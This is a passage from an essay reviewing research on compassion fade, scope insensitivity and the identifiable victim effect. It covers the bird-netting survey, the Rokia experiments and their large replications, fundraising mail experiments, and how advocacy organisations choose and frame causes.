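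Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated both experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The water-plane result replicated twice. In all three attempts to replicate the result with the jobs and transport programmes, people instead preferred to save the smaller proportion, and in two of the three this reversal was roughly as strong as the original effect or stronger. Because the effect changes direction with the method of comparison, it is unlikely to be a basic law of feeling.

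The percentages in the original water-plane questionnaire may explain some of this. Students read, for example, that the plane would allow 7% of a large camp's needs to be met instead of 5%. Slovic argues that percentages evoke more feeling than counts, because anyone can see that 80% is good and 20% is poor. The students might therefore have reacted to an unimpressive percentage without growing numb to the size of the disaster.

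Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also asked 165 students to imagine running a medical charity and to state the minimum number of lives a treatment must save to deserve $10 million. About 65% set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same minimum for every disease, with a median of only 100 lives.

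When the same students compared three treatments side by side and saw how many lives each would save, only about 16% ranked them by the proportion of lives saved, and a majority ranked them by the number. Slovic describes a similar result from Kogut and Ritov's work on sick children, in which 69% of people chose to help seven children in a group of eight rather than the eighth child. People do care about numbers when they judge two appeals together (joint evaluation), but most campaigns reach them one appeal at a time.

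### Birds in oil ponds

A striking case of scope insensitivity comes from a 1991 survey in which the American economist William Desvousges and his colleagues questioned 1,205 shoppers in two malls in and near Atlanta. They asked for the most each shopper's household would pay each year, through higher prices, to put wire netting over ponds of waste oil where migrating birds were dying. Depending on the version of the survey, the netting would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88.

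When the number of birds rose a hundredfold, from 2,000 to 200,000, the average payment rose by 10%, from $80 to $88. The elasticity is ln(88/80) ÷ ln(200,000/2,000), or about 0.02. With an elasticity of 0.5, the payment would have risen to $800. Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013) use the survey in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* to suggest that compassion soon reaches a ceiling.

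The shoppers may have been valuing something other than the birds. In trial runs, many people who were asked what the birds were worth to them estimated the cost of the netting instead, and some worried that children might fall into the ponds. Desvousges and his colleagues changed the wording to prevent both misunderstandings, but anyone who still estimated the cost of the netting had little reason to give a different answer for 200,000 birds than for a smaller number.

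The survey used contingent valuation, a method in which economists ask people what they would pay for something that isn't sold in any market. Defenders of the method object that the bird survey is a bad example of it. Carson and Mitchell (1995), in *Sequencing and nesting in contingent valuation surveys*, argue that poor design can make people look insensitive to scope when they aren't, and the people in their own test did respond to scope. In 1994, Carson and others published two large surveys, conducted in person with extensive visual aids, and both strongly rejected insensitivity. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Carson's review of the tests, records that Desvousges, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and other critics testified on behalf of oil and chemical companies. Polluters have an obvious interest in discrediting surveys that put a price on environmental damage, but that doesn't make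 the critics wrong.

The economists have a good case against complete insensitivity, but rejecting an elasticity of 0 does not establish an elasticity of 1. If people's answers rose with the square root of the number of birds, a decent survey would easily detect sensitivity to scope, yet people would still value each of 10,000 birds at a hundredth of the value of one alone. No one should expect answers to rise in proportion to the number of birds, because a household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds can't be expected to pay $8,000 to save 200,000.

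Economists have therefore argued about how much sensitivity is enough. An expert panel of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration said it would judge a survey unreliable if it showed "inadequate responsiveness" to the scale of the damage. In 2012, Desvousges and two co-authors proposed criteria for adequacy and found that nearly all earlier surveys lacked the data needed to apply them. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, who had a survey of their own to defend, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016). The bird survey shows what can happen when people see one number with nothing to compare it with, but it is a poor guide to how flat the curve usually is.

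### One child against two

The evidence that concern falls as the number of victims grows comes from much smaller numbers. In the Swedish experiment with Rokia and Moussa, students gave less, and felt less positive about giving, when their money would go to both children than when it would go to either one alone. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues measured both what people said they felt and their bodily responses, and concluded that compassion may start to decline when a second life is in danger.

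They also reversed the decline by describing several people as more of a single unit. This suggests that the decline depends partly on how people picture a group. A campaigner presenting four hungry children might do better to introduce them as a family than as four separate cases.

Slovic extrapolates a long way, from two children to 800,000 deaths. An experiment with two children can't show how concern changes at the much larger numbers that matter for genocide.

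### Why feeling might fail to grow

Slovic attributes the curves mainly to limits on attention and imagery. People see an individual as a coherent whole and form a clear impression of her, but they form only a vague impression of a crowd. The experiment that presented several lives as a unit fits this explanation well.

Another explanation is that helping a few people seems insignificant when many others will go without. A donor may feel just as sorry for the victims but doubt that her $5 will achieve anything. Experimenters can test this by keeping the number of people helped the same and adding others who can't be helped. If the donor's doubts are the cause, she should give less as the number of people who can't be helped grows, and the total number of victims should matter much less when her gift would help all of them.

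Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, combined two explanations in one model. They proposed that identifying a victim gives donors a clearer mental image, which increases their sympathy, and that larger numbers make a gift seem less useful, so donors would feel less regret if they gave nothing. In the first study, 168 people in Bonn read about one or five children from a group of 100 who needed food, and said how much they would give. The data supported the explanation based on imagery and sympathy, but the number of children had no detectable effect on how useful people thought a gift would be. The second study, in Oregon, used real donations and added statistics about the wider need. It found some support for the explanation based on usefulness and regret, but sympathy no longer predicted donations.

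Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, propose that groups of victims could arouse strong feelings, but people prevent this. Someone who expects to be asked for money may sense that compassion for eight children will be expensive or overwhelming, and so suppress her feelings. In a preliminary study, students thought that eight children from Darfur would cost more to help than one.

Researchers can test this explanation against Slovic's by varying whether people expect to be asked for help. If people simply find groups hard to picture, they should feel less for eight children than for one even when they expect no request. If they are suppressing their feelings to avoid the cost, they should feel less for the eight only when they expect a request.

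Cameron and Payne showed 120 students photographs of one or eight children from Darfur. Half the students expected to be asked how much they would donate, and the rest expected only to describe their feelings. Students who didn't expect a donation request felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who did expect a request felt slightly less for eight, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment offers some evidence that expecting a donation request suppresses compassion, but little evidence that compassion falls as the number of victims grows.

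In a second experiment, 60 students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they felt about one, four or eight children. Only those who reported being good at managing their emotions felt clearly less upset about the larger groups. Their feelings for a group never built up. If they had felt a shock and then pushed it away, the feelings would have surged and then subsided. In a third experiment, students were told either to stay detached or to let themselves feel. Those told to stay detached ended up less upset about eight children than about one, while the number made no reliable difference to the others. But the instruction to stay detached didn't reliably change how students felt about eight children, where suppression should have had its clearest effect.

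Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the experiment on expected requests with 1,177 Americans. People felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a request. This may be partly because the instructions didn't control what people expected. More than half of those who had read nothing about a donation expected a request, and a third of those who had read about one did not. Hagman and colleagues therefore sorted people by what they said they expected. Even then, those who expected a request felt more compassion for eight children than for one, and they reported more compassion overall than those who didn't.

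Slovic co-wrote the study and has an obvious stake in the rival explanation, but the result is at least as much of a problem for him. His collapsing curve predicts less feeling for eight children than for one, whereas people in this much larger sample felt slightly more for eight. When they imagined having $25 to give away, the number of children made no reliable difference to how much they offered. Slovic argues that weak feelings lead to weak help, but here the stronger feelings for the larger group did not reliably increase help.

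### Who is less affected

Some people's concern doesn't seem to fall as the group in need gets larger. Markowitz and colleagues told 181 American students that a hurricane had destroyed the breeding platforms of some wood storks, and that volunteers planned to rebuild 450 platforms. They described the whole population as either 1,100 or 25,000 birds. Students who didn't consider themselves environmentalists said they would give an average of $14.46 when the population was small and $9.49 when it was large. The environmentalists would give $18.08 and $19.00, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second experiment compared a single polar bear that had a name with the world's polar bears. Again, only the non-environmentalists offered less for the larger group.

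Markowitz and colleagues suggest that committed environmentalists treat any appeal as a reminder of a problem they already know about, while other people rely on the appeal alone. The evidence is fairly thin, because the donations were hypothetical and, in the stork experiment, the difference between the two kinds of student was reliable for volunteering but not for money. If the explanation is right, it creates a practical problem for campaigns, because the people who write environmental groups' leaflets are mostly environmentalists and may be the last to notice that large numbers don't move other readers.

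Experience may matter as well as commitment. *How Life Adversity Can Make Us Resistant to Psychic Numbing* (Quist, 2019) describes research by the psychologists Daniel Lim and David DeSteno, who found that people who had suffered severe adversity were more resistant to numbing.

Markowitz and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which people supported climate policies more strongly after reading about the threat to all polar bears than after reading about the threat to one. People judging a policy have more reason than donors to care about the size of the problem.

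### Acting when nobody feels anything

Slovic sees some use for vivid images. He would like reporters to cover genocide as intensely as they covered the 2004 Asian tsunami, and he suggests bringing people from Darfur into American communities and homes to tell their stories. But he doesn't want to rely mainly on images, partly because people who respond strongly to one animal can easily overlook a massacre that nobody has photographed. During Britain's foot-and-mouth epidemic in 2001, the authorities slaughtered millions of cattle, and the government changed its policy after a newspaper printed a photograph of a twelve-day-old calf called Phoenix. In another case, rescuers spent $48,000 trying to save a dog from a tanker adrift in the Pacific.

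Slovic's main conclusion is that people should use System 2 to decide in advance, by creating laws that apply whether or not the public feels anything. He wants the response to depend on how many people are in danger, even if nobody has identified an individual victim like Rokia. Advising a charity to show donors one child is a different approach, because it uses donors' feelings as they are to raise more money. The fundraiser has to do it again for the next appeal, and the victims of a disaster without a good photograph get less.

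Such a law would have to be hard for officials to evade. In September 2004, the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, called the killings in Darfur genocide. The next year, President Bush stood beside the casket of the civil rights activist Rosa Parks in the Capitol, and at almost the same time Congress cut $50 million that would have helped to pay for African Union peacekeepers in Darfur. Slovic cites this contrast as an example of honouring one person while neglecting millions. The cut also shows that an official finding of genocide achieves little when no law requires money or troops to follow.

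## The view that one victim moves people no more than many

Most sceptics agree with Slovic that people pay little attention to the number of victims, but they doubt that people reliably prefer one identified victim to a crowd. If they are right, a charity that gets $5 from the average donor with Lena's photograph would also get about $5 by describing a million sick children. Donors would still be ignoring the number of children, but a campaigner with nobody to photograph would lose little.

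Sceptics mainly object that the best-known experiments were small, with only about 30 to 120 readers for each version of an appeal. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016), a meta-analysis, averaged 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of .05 between seeing an identified victim and helping. The effect was reliable mainly when the appeal concerned a single victim, or when it asked for money and showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little blame for her situation. Traditional charity posters fit this description, but many campaigns are about adults, and many ask for something other than money.

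An average is misleading if researchers never published the experiments that found no effect. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, point out that the three studies in the set with the most statistical power found almost no effect. One of them had 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004. They also report a reanalysis by Maier, Wong and Feldman, who used statistical models that allow for missing studies and found moderate evidence of publication bias, meaning that positive results were more likely to be published. After they corrected for this bias, the average correlation fell to .002. By their calculation, the data were about 15 times as likely if the effect didn't exist as if it did.

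The reanalysis averages experiments that differed in many ways, so it can't rule out an effect in particular circumstances. But it shifts the burden of proof to anyone who says that appeals featuring identified victims generally raise more money.

### How small is a correlation of .05?

With two groups of equal size, a correlation r converts to a standardised difference d = 2r ÷ √(1 − r²), so a correlation of .05 gives a d of about 0.10. If donations follow a bell curve, the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the identified victim gives more than a randomly chosen person who saw statistics is Φ(d ÷ √2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a d of 0.10, this chance is 53%, compared with 50% if the appeals worked equally well.

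Small effects are also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual threshold of significance, a researcher needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people in each group.

| Estimate | d | Chance that the person shown the identified victim gives more | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein, laboratory game | 0.59 | 66% | 45 |
| Small and Loewenstein, Habitat letter | 0.26 | 57% | 230 |
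| Lee and Feeley, average of 41 results | 0.10 | 53% | 1,570 |
| Maier and colleagues, after allowing for publication bias | 0.004 | 50.1% | 980,000 |

A tiny effect could produce a literature full of large ones. If the true d is 0.10, an experiment with 50 people in each group has only about an 8% chance of a significant result. The observed d would have to be at least 0.39 or so, about four times the true value. If journals publish only the significant results, readers will see only exaggerated effects.

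A fundraiser could fairly object that a correlation is a poor measure of what matters to her. Suppose two people in every thousand respond to a letter full of statistics, and four respond to a letter about one person. The second letter doubles the number of donors, yet the correlation is only about .02, because nearly everybody ignores both letters. When half of all readers give, the same correlation means a rise from 50% to 52%. So a correlation of .05 could be very valuable in a mass mailing, although it matters little in a laboratory experiment. Even a correlation of .002 would mean an increase from two donors in every thousand to about 2.2.

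### Two attempts to repeat the classic experiments

Maier, Wong and Feldman also repeated the experiments in which Small and colleagues showed people Rokia, statistics about hunger, or both. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. People said how much they would give but didn't actually donate. They offered no more for Rokia than for the statistical victims. The best estimate was that the choice of victim explained none of the variation in donations, and the 95% confidence interval went no higher than 0.3%. Rokia therefore had no advantage that adding statistics or teaching people about the effect could remove. Maier and colleagues suggest that scope insensitivity describes people's behaviour better than an identifiable victim effect does.

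Majumder and colleagues preregistered a replication of Kogut and Ritov's second experiment, which had tested 112 Israeli students. They analysed answers from 1,835 Americans. Each participant read about either one sick child or a group of eight, who would die unless somebody raised $500,000 for a new drug. Some participants learned nothing more about the children. Others saw names, ages and photographs, and some versions also identified the children as American or Russian. Participants then imagined that they had just earned $5 and chose how many dollars to donate.

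In the replication, the average offer was about $3 in every version. Readers offered no more for one child than for eight, with or without a name and photograph, and they felt no more distress or sympathy for one. The combination of number and personal details explained about 0.1% of the variation in offers, compared with about 6% in the original experiment.

The replication used eight versions of the story, with only about 230 readers for each. By the formula above, that is enough to detect a d of about 0.26 between two versions. The replication is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the original, but it could easily have missed one as small as Lee and Feeley's average.

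Personal details did matter when they marked the children as foreign. Readers offered less for Russian children than for American children (d = 0.24) or children they knew nothing about (d = 0.19). They also felt less distress and sympathy for the Russian children.

### Possible reasons for the failures

Some defenders of the identified victim effect have not changed their minds. Deborah Small, who ran several of the original experiments, said on the podcast Social Science Bites (2023) that a specific hungry child tends to bring in more donations than a statistic about tens of thousands of hungry children. Defenders can point to several features of the replications that might have hidden a real effect.

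One objection is that nobody had to pay. This is reasonable for Maier and colleagues' study, because the people who originally read about Rokia were giving away cash. But Kogut and Ritov's second experiment also asked people only what they would give, so anyone who counts it as evidence for the effect has to count Majumder and colleagues' result as evidence against it.

The photographs could also have affected the result. Majumder and colleagues slightly distorted Kogut and Ritov's original pictures, and the distorted pictures may be less moving. Their readers clearly noticed the other personal details, though, because they treated Russian children differently. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) test the objection better in *The elusive power of the individual victim*. They chose pictures of three children whom people in a pilot test had found about equally attractive, warm and sad.

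In that experiment, 1,085 Americans read almost the same story about hunger, featuring either Rokia or girls across Kenya and accompanied by a child's photograph, a map or no picture. Unlike the original letters, the two stories had the same format, promised the same use of the money and concerned only children. Neither the number of victims nor the picture reliably affected people's feelings, their willingness to volunteer or how much of a possible $50 prize they pledged. The experiment was close to the ideal case in Lee and Feeley's review: an innocent child, poverty, a photograph and a request for money. Hart and colleagues concede that their study may have been too small to detect an effect as weak as the one Lee and Feeley found.

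Hart and colleagues had already tested appeals for poor single mothers on 924 other Americans. Each appeal featured one woman, five women, millions, or one woman alongside the millions. Again, the number of women made no reliable difference. People felt more for American mothers than for Kenyan ones and were readier to volunteer for them, but they pledged about the same amount to both.

A third objection is that Americans who fill in surveys for small payments may not respond like Israeli students, perhaps because they are distracted or tired of emotional stories. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, recruited 1,403 Americans through the same online service as Majumder and colleagues and repeated an older set of experiments on inefficient giving. The old results mostly held up. People preferred to help their own group (d = 0.52) and avoided charities that seemed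 wasteful (d = 0.70). People recruited this way evidently do read charity questions and respond to some of them as expected. The comparison isn't perfect, because some of the preferences, such as the one for spreading money over several charities, appear only when people compare charities directly, which makes differences easier to notice.

The $5 limit is a more serious problem, and Majumder and colleagues raise it themselves. About 36% of people who read about named American children offered the full $5, and some of them might have offered more for one child than for eight without the limit. Kogut and Ritov let people name any sum. But the replication still detected the lower offers for Russian children, and the limit can't explain why people felt no more distress for one child.

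Neither replication tested Small and Loewenstein's original comparison between someone already chosen and someone still to be chosen. Their result may or may not hold up in a large replication, but experiments on names and photographs don't refute it.

### Letters to real donors

Charities have run much larger tests with real money. In *The identifiable victim effect in charitable giving*, Lesner and Rasmussen (2014) sent fundraising letters to 25,797 people who had given to a charity before. Letters about one identifiable victim did not bring in significantly larger donations than letters about a statistical victim, and the experiment is hard to dismiss as too small.

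An experiment in India found the opposite. Sudhir, Roy and Cherian (2016), in *Do Sympathy Biases Induce Charitable Giving*, wrote to about 185,000 people who had never given to HelpAge India, a charity for the elderly. They varied several features of the letter at random. A summary of the study, *Carefully chosen wording can increase donations by over 300 percent* (2016), gives the results:

| Change to the letter | Rise in donations |
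|---|---|
| A named individual instead of an unnamed group | 110% |
| A request for a monthly sum instead of a daily one | 66% |
| A beneficiary of the donor's own religion instead of another | 55% |
| Someone who had fallen into poverty instead of someone whose past the letter left out | 33% |

This is the best evidence the defenders have, because strangers gave real money and didn't know they were in an experiment. But the letters changed both the number of beneficiaries and the personal details, as the comparison between Lena and a million children does, so the evidence doesn't show which change had the effect.

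The two mailings also reached different kinds of people. Lesner and Rasmussen wrote only to existing donors, who already knew the charity and might give regardless of what the letter said. When Sudhir and colleagues wrote to more than 100,000 of HelpAge India's past donors, the change in wording had a smaller percentage effect than it had on other people, but the effect was still clear, whereas Lesner and Rasmussen found none. Perhaps the victim's story matters most to people who have no other reason to trust the charity. If so, a campaign that depends on new supporters would gain more from identified victims than one that depends on its members.

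There is also some evidence from Kiva, a website where members of the public lend small sums to borrowers in poor countries. Jeff Galak, Deborah Small and Andrew Stephen found in 2011 that lenders favoured individual borrowers over groups. The pattern has practical importance because the lenders were making their own choices. But borrowers were not randomly assigned to groups, so group loans may differ from individual ones in size or purpose. Lenders who hope to be repaid may also consider risk as well as need.

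In India, a name can also reveal someone's religion or caste. Deshpande and Spears (2016), in *Who Is the Identifiable Victim*, warn that identified people from low-ranking groups may not prompt the same charity as others. The extra donations for beneficiaries of the reader's own religion and the lower American offers for Russian children are consistent with this. Which victim a campaign shows may matter more than whether it shows one.

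### Does a number spoil a story?

Small and colleagues' most worrying result for campaigners was that people gave less to Rokia when the letter also contained statistics. Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, tested something similar in a preregistered experiment. They showed each of 460 people one of three videos about hunger and displacement in Somalia, each about five and a half minutes long. One told the stories of Somali people and families, with photographs, another presented charts and maps, and the third was half stories and half data. Viewers could then donate any part of a $2 bonus.

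Participants gave an average of $1.02 after the stories, $0.86 after the data and $0.75 after the mixture. Only the difference between the stories and the mixture was statistically significant. The study therefore gives some support to the claim that adding statistics to a story reduces donations, and less to the claim that stories raise more than statistics. With about 150 people in each group, it could have missed a modest advantage for stories over statistics alone. It also didn't test the effect of a single victim, because the stories were about several people.

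Other kinds of information seem to do less harm. In *The effect of effectiveness*, Karlan and Wood describe a mailing by the charity Freedom from Hunger in which every letter included the story of one beneficiary. Some letters also included scientific evidence that the programme worked. On average, the evidence changed neither how many people gave nor how much they gave, though people who had previously given large amounts responded better to it than those who had given small amounts.

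Adding an argument to an appeal about one child didn't reliably reduce donations either. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) offered 975 Americans a chance of winning $100 and asked them to commit part of it in advance to a charity that fights poverty. Some read an appeal with a photograph of one poor child. Others read a version of the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that someone who would save a child from drowning in a shallow pond should also help distant children. People committed an average of $45.51 after the photograph, $41.83 after the argument and $35.66 after no appeal, but the difference between the photograph and the argument was not reliable. People who got both committed $47.40 when the argument came first and $43.94 when it came last, and neither amount differed reliably from the average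 for either appeal alone.

Slovic was among the researchers, and the appeal with the photograph followed the pattern of his own work on Rokia. The appeal worked, but Singer's argument, which had no photograph, worked about as well. That argument depends on the reader imagining one drowning child, so the result doesn't quite show that reason can replace stories of single victims.

These experiments suggest that the content of the added information matters. A donor who reads evidence that a programme works learns that her gift will be useful, whereas the total number of people who need help may make the gift seem trivial. None of the experiments compared these two kinds of information directly, so this explanation is a guess.

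### Less help without less feeling

The strongest general evidence against the sceptics comes from *Helping one or helping many* (Butts and colleagues, 2019), which combined 95 independent samples with 13,259 people in total. As the number of victims grew, people helped less and said they intended to help less. If this is right, larger numbers reduce help, as Slovic's collapsing curve predicts, rather than merely failing to increase it.

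But the average sample in the meta-analysis had only about 140 people. Split into two equal groups, a sample of that size can reliably detect only an effect of about d = 0.47 or larger. Publication bias distorts an average most when the studies are small, and correcting for it brought Lee and Feeley's average almost to zero in the reanalysis. Both preregistered replications of the classic experiments also came after the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis is a reason to keep testing compassion fade, but it doesn't outweigh a large experiment that found no sign of it.

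The results also fit poorly with Slovic's explanation. When Butts and colleagues examined why people helped larger groups less, they found that people expected to feel less good about helping and thought their help would achieve less, but group size had no significant effect on their concern for the victims. Similarly, Lee-Robbins and Adar found that the video that mixed stories with data reduced donations even after they controlled for how upset people said they were. If donors hold back because a gift seems useless, "numbing" is the wrong word. A charity could respond by showing what each gift achieves, and wouldn't need to hide the scale of the problem.

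### One known patient or three unknown ones

The results also depend on whether people see one appeal or two. In an experiment by Christopher Hsee, people who saw only one dictionary were willing to pay more for an undamaged one with 10,000 entries than for one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay more for the larger one. A torn cover is easy to notice, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they have something to compare it with.

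The number of lives saved may be like the number of entries. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) reports ten experiments with 9,187 people. Two of the experiments, one about children with cancer and one about COVID-19, tested identified patients. People rated medical projects from 0 to 100, divided a hypothetical budget, or chose between two projects. The projects cost the same and treated three unidentified patients, three identified patients or one identified patient. The table gives the cancer figure first, then the COVID-19 figure.

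| How people judged | Three identified or three unidentified | One identified or three unidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings, each project seen alone | 87 to 80; 70 to 60 | 80 to 80; 56 to 60 |
| Average ratings, both projects seen together | 89 to 84; 77 to 72 | 63 to 87; 49 to 77 |
| Share who chose the identified patients | 73%; 65% | 13%; 13% |

When the projects treated the same number of people, identifying the patients raised ratings. A person who saw only the identified patients would give a higher rating than one who saw only the unidentified patients about 61 or 62 times in 100, a larger effect than Lee and Feeley's average implies. But when people who had seen a single project said what share of a budget it should get, the identified patients had no reliable advantage. Giving a sympathetic rating requires no sacrifice, while the budget question at least made people consider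 other uses for the money.

Treating one identified patient never did better than treating three unidentified ones. The two projects got about the same ratings from people who saw only one of them, so these people ignored either the difference in numbers or the difference in identification, or let one cancel the other. When people could compare the projects, about 87% chose to treat the three. Three identified patients also got a higher average rating than one identified patient from groups that each saw only one project (87 to 80 for cancer and 70 to 56 for COVID-19), which is the opposite of what a singularity effect would produce.

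This matters for campaigns because their opponents can compare the one victim with a larger group. A poster with one patient's photograph may do well when people see it on its own. If a rival points out that the same money would save three other patients, most people will probably change sides despite the photograph.

The share of a group that a project could save had a much bigger effect than identifying a victim. In one of Erlandsson's experiments, people gave an average rating of 79 to a project that would treat all six patients who needed it and 44 to one that would treat six out of a hundred, even though each person saw only one project. This agrees with Jenni and Loewenstein's finding about the highway interchange, and it suggests that a campaigner may gain more from describing a small group that she can save entirely than from identifying a victim.

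Erlandsson also varied when the help would arrive, and the delay mattered much more when people compared two projects than when they saw only one. People who saw one project rated it about the same whether it would treat six patients now or in a year. When other people had to choose between the two, 67 out of 68 picked the patients who needed treatment now. In another comparison, about 80% chose to treat four patients now rather than six in a year.

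## Whether sympathy becomes political pressure

Donors in the charity experiments had an envelope in front of them, so anyone who felt sorry for Rokia could give money immediately. Someone who feels sorry for a government's victims usually needs an organisation to tell her whom to write to and what to demand, and that organisation must first have chosen to work on the issue. Some political scientists think this choice determines whether most causes succeed or fail before the public has heard of them.

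The American political scientist Clifford Bob argues in *The Marketing of Rebellion* (2005) that far more groups want help from abroad than the big campaigning organisations can support. The groups compete by finding out what an organisation such as Amnesty or Greenpeace campaigns on and presenting their grievances to match. One of Bob's main cases is the Ogoni, a small people in the oil-producing Niger Delta. Their leaders first demanded political autonomy and a share of the oil money, and the foreign organisations they approached turned them down. They won much more support once they presented the Ogoni as victims of Shell's pollution, although oil had already been spilling for decades.

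Bob calls the big organisations gatekeepers. A gatekeeper organisation is a large, central campaigning body whose adoption of an issue brings other organisations in. Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, wanted to know how gatekeepers choose. They held focus groups with practitioners in human security, a field that deals with threats to civilians such as landmines and the use of child soldiers. The practitioners gave five sets of reasons:

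- **The entrepreneur.** Who is proposing the issue, and how credible and well connected they are.
- **The adopter.** Whether the issue suits the organisation's mandate, budget and staff.
- **The political context.** What governments, donors and the press are paying attention to.
- **The issue.** Who the victims are, what is happening to them, and whether anyone can stop it.
- **Relations within the network.** Which other organisations already work on the problem, and how it fits with their issues.

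When the practitioners discussed particular issues, they brought up the last two much more consistently than the others. Carpenter and her colleagues think the two are connected, because relations between organisations shape how attractive an issue looks. A problem that clearly belongs to one organisation's field seems well defined and winnable, but the same problem may seem hopelessly complicated if it lies between two fields and neither side wants to act first. People do not always describe their own decisions accurately, but these participants had little reason to exaggerate the importance of territory, since talking only about victims would have made them look better.

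Carpenter's earlier paper, *Studying Issue (Non)-Adoption in Transnational Advocacy Networks* (2007), shows how a cause can fail despite having the right kind of victim. Carpenter asked humanitarian practitioners about the stigma suffered by children born of wartime rape. The children are blameless and many suffer badly, but campaigners had given them little attention. Carpenter concluded that whether campaigners take up an issue depends mainly on what happens across networks working on different issues, and less on what happens inside any one of them. Children's organisations can see these children as a matter for groups that work on sexual violence, while those groups can see the mothers as their concern. Publicity is also difficult, because a photograph of a named child may add to the stigma.

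Campaigns can also start before anyone has been hurt. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter asks why humanitarian campaigners set out to ban autonomous weapons when the weapons did not yet exist and the public had barely heard of them. They could have chosen depleted uranium munitions, which critics say have harmed the health of thousands of people, or drones, which already worried the public. Having injured people was therefore not enough to get the children's cause adopted, and autonomous weapons became a cause without any. Two cases can't overturn the pattern that Keck and Sikkink found, but they suggest that much of the choice of causes is made inside organisations.

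Victims could still matter a great deal in this process, even if the public gives no more to one named child than to eight, as the large replications found. A campaigner who brings a survivor to a meeting needs to persuade perhaps a dozen people. If they adopt the issue, dozens of other organisations may follow, along with their members, lawyers and contacts in government. The donation experiments don't rule this out, because none of them tested gatekeepers.

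There are two reasons to doubt that gatekeepers respond to a victim as donors are thought to. They usually compare several proposals, and Erlandsson found that most people comparing two medical projects preferred treating three unidentified patients to treating one identified patient. They also have professional reasons to consider evidence and the chance of winning. But they may choose an issue with a photogenic victim because they expect the public to respond to her. In that case, widespread belief in the identifiable victim effect would help some causes and hurt others, whether or not the belief is true.

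### From a story to a signature

Once a gatekeeper has taken up an issue, it has to decide what to tell the public. McEntire, Leiby and Krain (2015), in *Human Rights Organizations as Agents of Change*, identified the three most common techniques and tested them in a campaign against sleep deprivation. A personal appeal told one victim's story, an informational appeal explained the practice, and a motivational appeal told readers they had the power to change things. Participants read one of the three appeals or no campaign material. The researchers explain in OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights lab* that the sleep deprivation took place during police interrogations, that they invented the organisation behind the campaign, and that they asked participants to sign a petition.

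All three appeals did more to change people's opinions than to make them act. The personal story worked most consistently. People who read it felt that they knew more about the issue, reacted more emotionally, and were more willing to reject the practice and to join a campaign against it. According to the researchers, the other two appeals were generally ineffective at getting people to act.

This is the most direct experimental support for the link between sympathy and political action, and it concerns the kind of issue Keck and Sikkink describe. But signing takes almost no effort, and we can infer little from this experiment about how many readers would write to prison governors for years, as Amnesty's early members did. The evidence that the story worked is also stronger than the evidence about why. The researchers report that readers who felt more empathy for the victim were more likely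 to act, but they didn't assign people to feel empathy. Someone who already detested police abuse might have felt more empathy and signed more readily, without the empathy causing them to sign.

Anspach and Draguljic (2019), in *Effective Advocacy*, found something similar outside human rights when they tested appeals for an environmental campaign about fish. Motivational messages, which are meant to convince readers that they can make a difference, failed to do so. Personal and economic appeals both worked better, the personal ones partly by arousing sadness and anger. Focusing on an injured individual may be one of several ways to make a distant problem feel close.

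In *How combining framing strategies affects human rights micromobilization*, McEntire, Leiby and Krain (2017) repeated the sleep deprivation campaign with the appeals combined. Adding information or a call to action to the personal story made it neither more nor less effective. In a third study, which asked for money instead of signatures, they found that information about the nature and scope of the crisis was important alongside the victim's story. By contrast, Small and colleagues had found that donors gave less to Rokia when the letter included statistics. But the two requests were different. Rokia's donors were helping one girl, and the number of other hungry children made no difference to what she needed. Someone who pays an organisation to fight an abuse may want to know that the abuse is common.

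The choice of victim also matters. *Human rights lab* describes work by Courtenay Conrad and colleagues, who found that Americans were more supportive of torture when the victim had an Arabic name. It also cites Ana Bracic and Amanda Murdie, who found that governments can discredit prisoners of conscience by calling them terrorists. In a later experiment, Michele Leiby, Angela Bos and Matthew Krain found that readers saw victims in stereotypically feminine roles as more innocent and vulnerable. Readers who saw a victim this way were more likely to regard her treatment as a rights violation and to act. However, the feminine roles had no direct effect on attitudes or willingness to act, so a campaign that relies on the stereotype may gain little from it. Such a campaign may also leave men in the same danger with less help, as some scholars have complained of appeals for "innocent women and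 children".

### Who gets the blame

Sympathy puts pressure on a government only if people hold it responsible. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that stories about individuals can lead people to blame someone else. He distinguished *episodic* news, which covers a particular event or person (such as one homeless family), from *thematic* news, which covers trends, causes and policies (such as rents and housing benefit).

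Iyengar ran a series of experiments on television reports about crime, poverty and unemployment. According to Springer and Harwood's summary, viewers of thematic coverage held society responsible, for example by pointing to failed government programmes or the state of the economy. Viewers of episodic reports, about particular poor people, were more likely to hold the poor responsible for their own poverty. Iyengar (1996) argues in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* that television's preference for episodic stories hides the connection between social problems and what political leaders do or fail to do.

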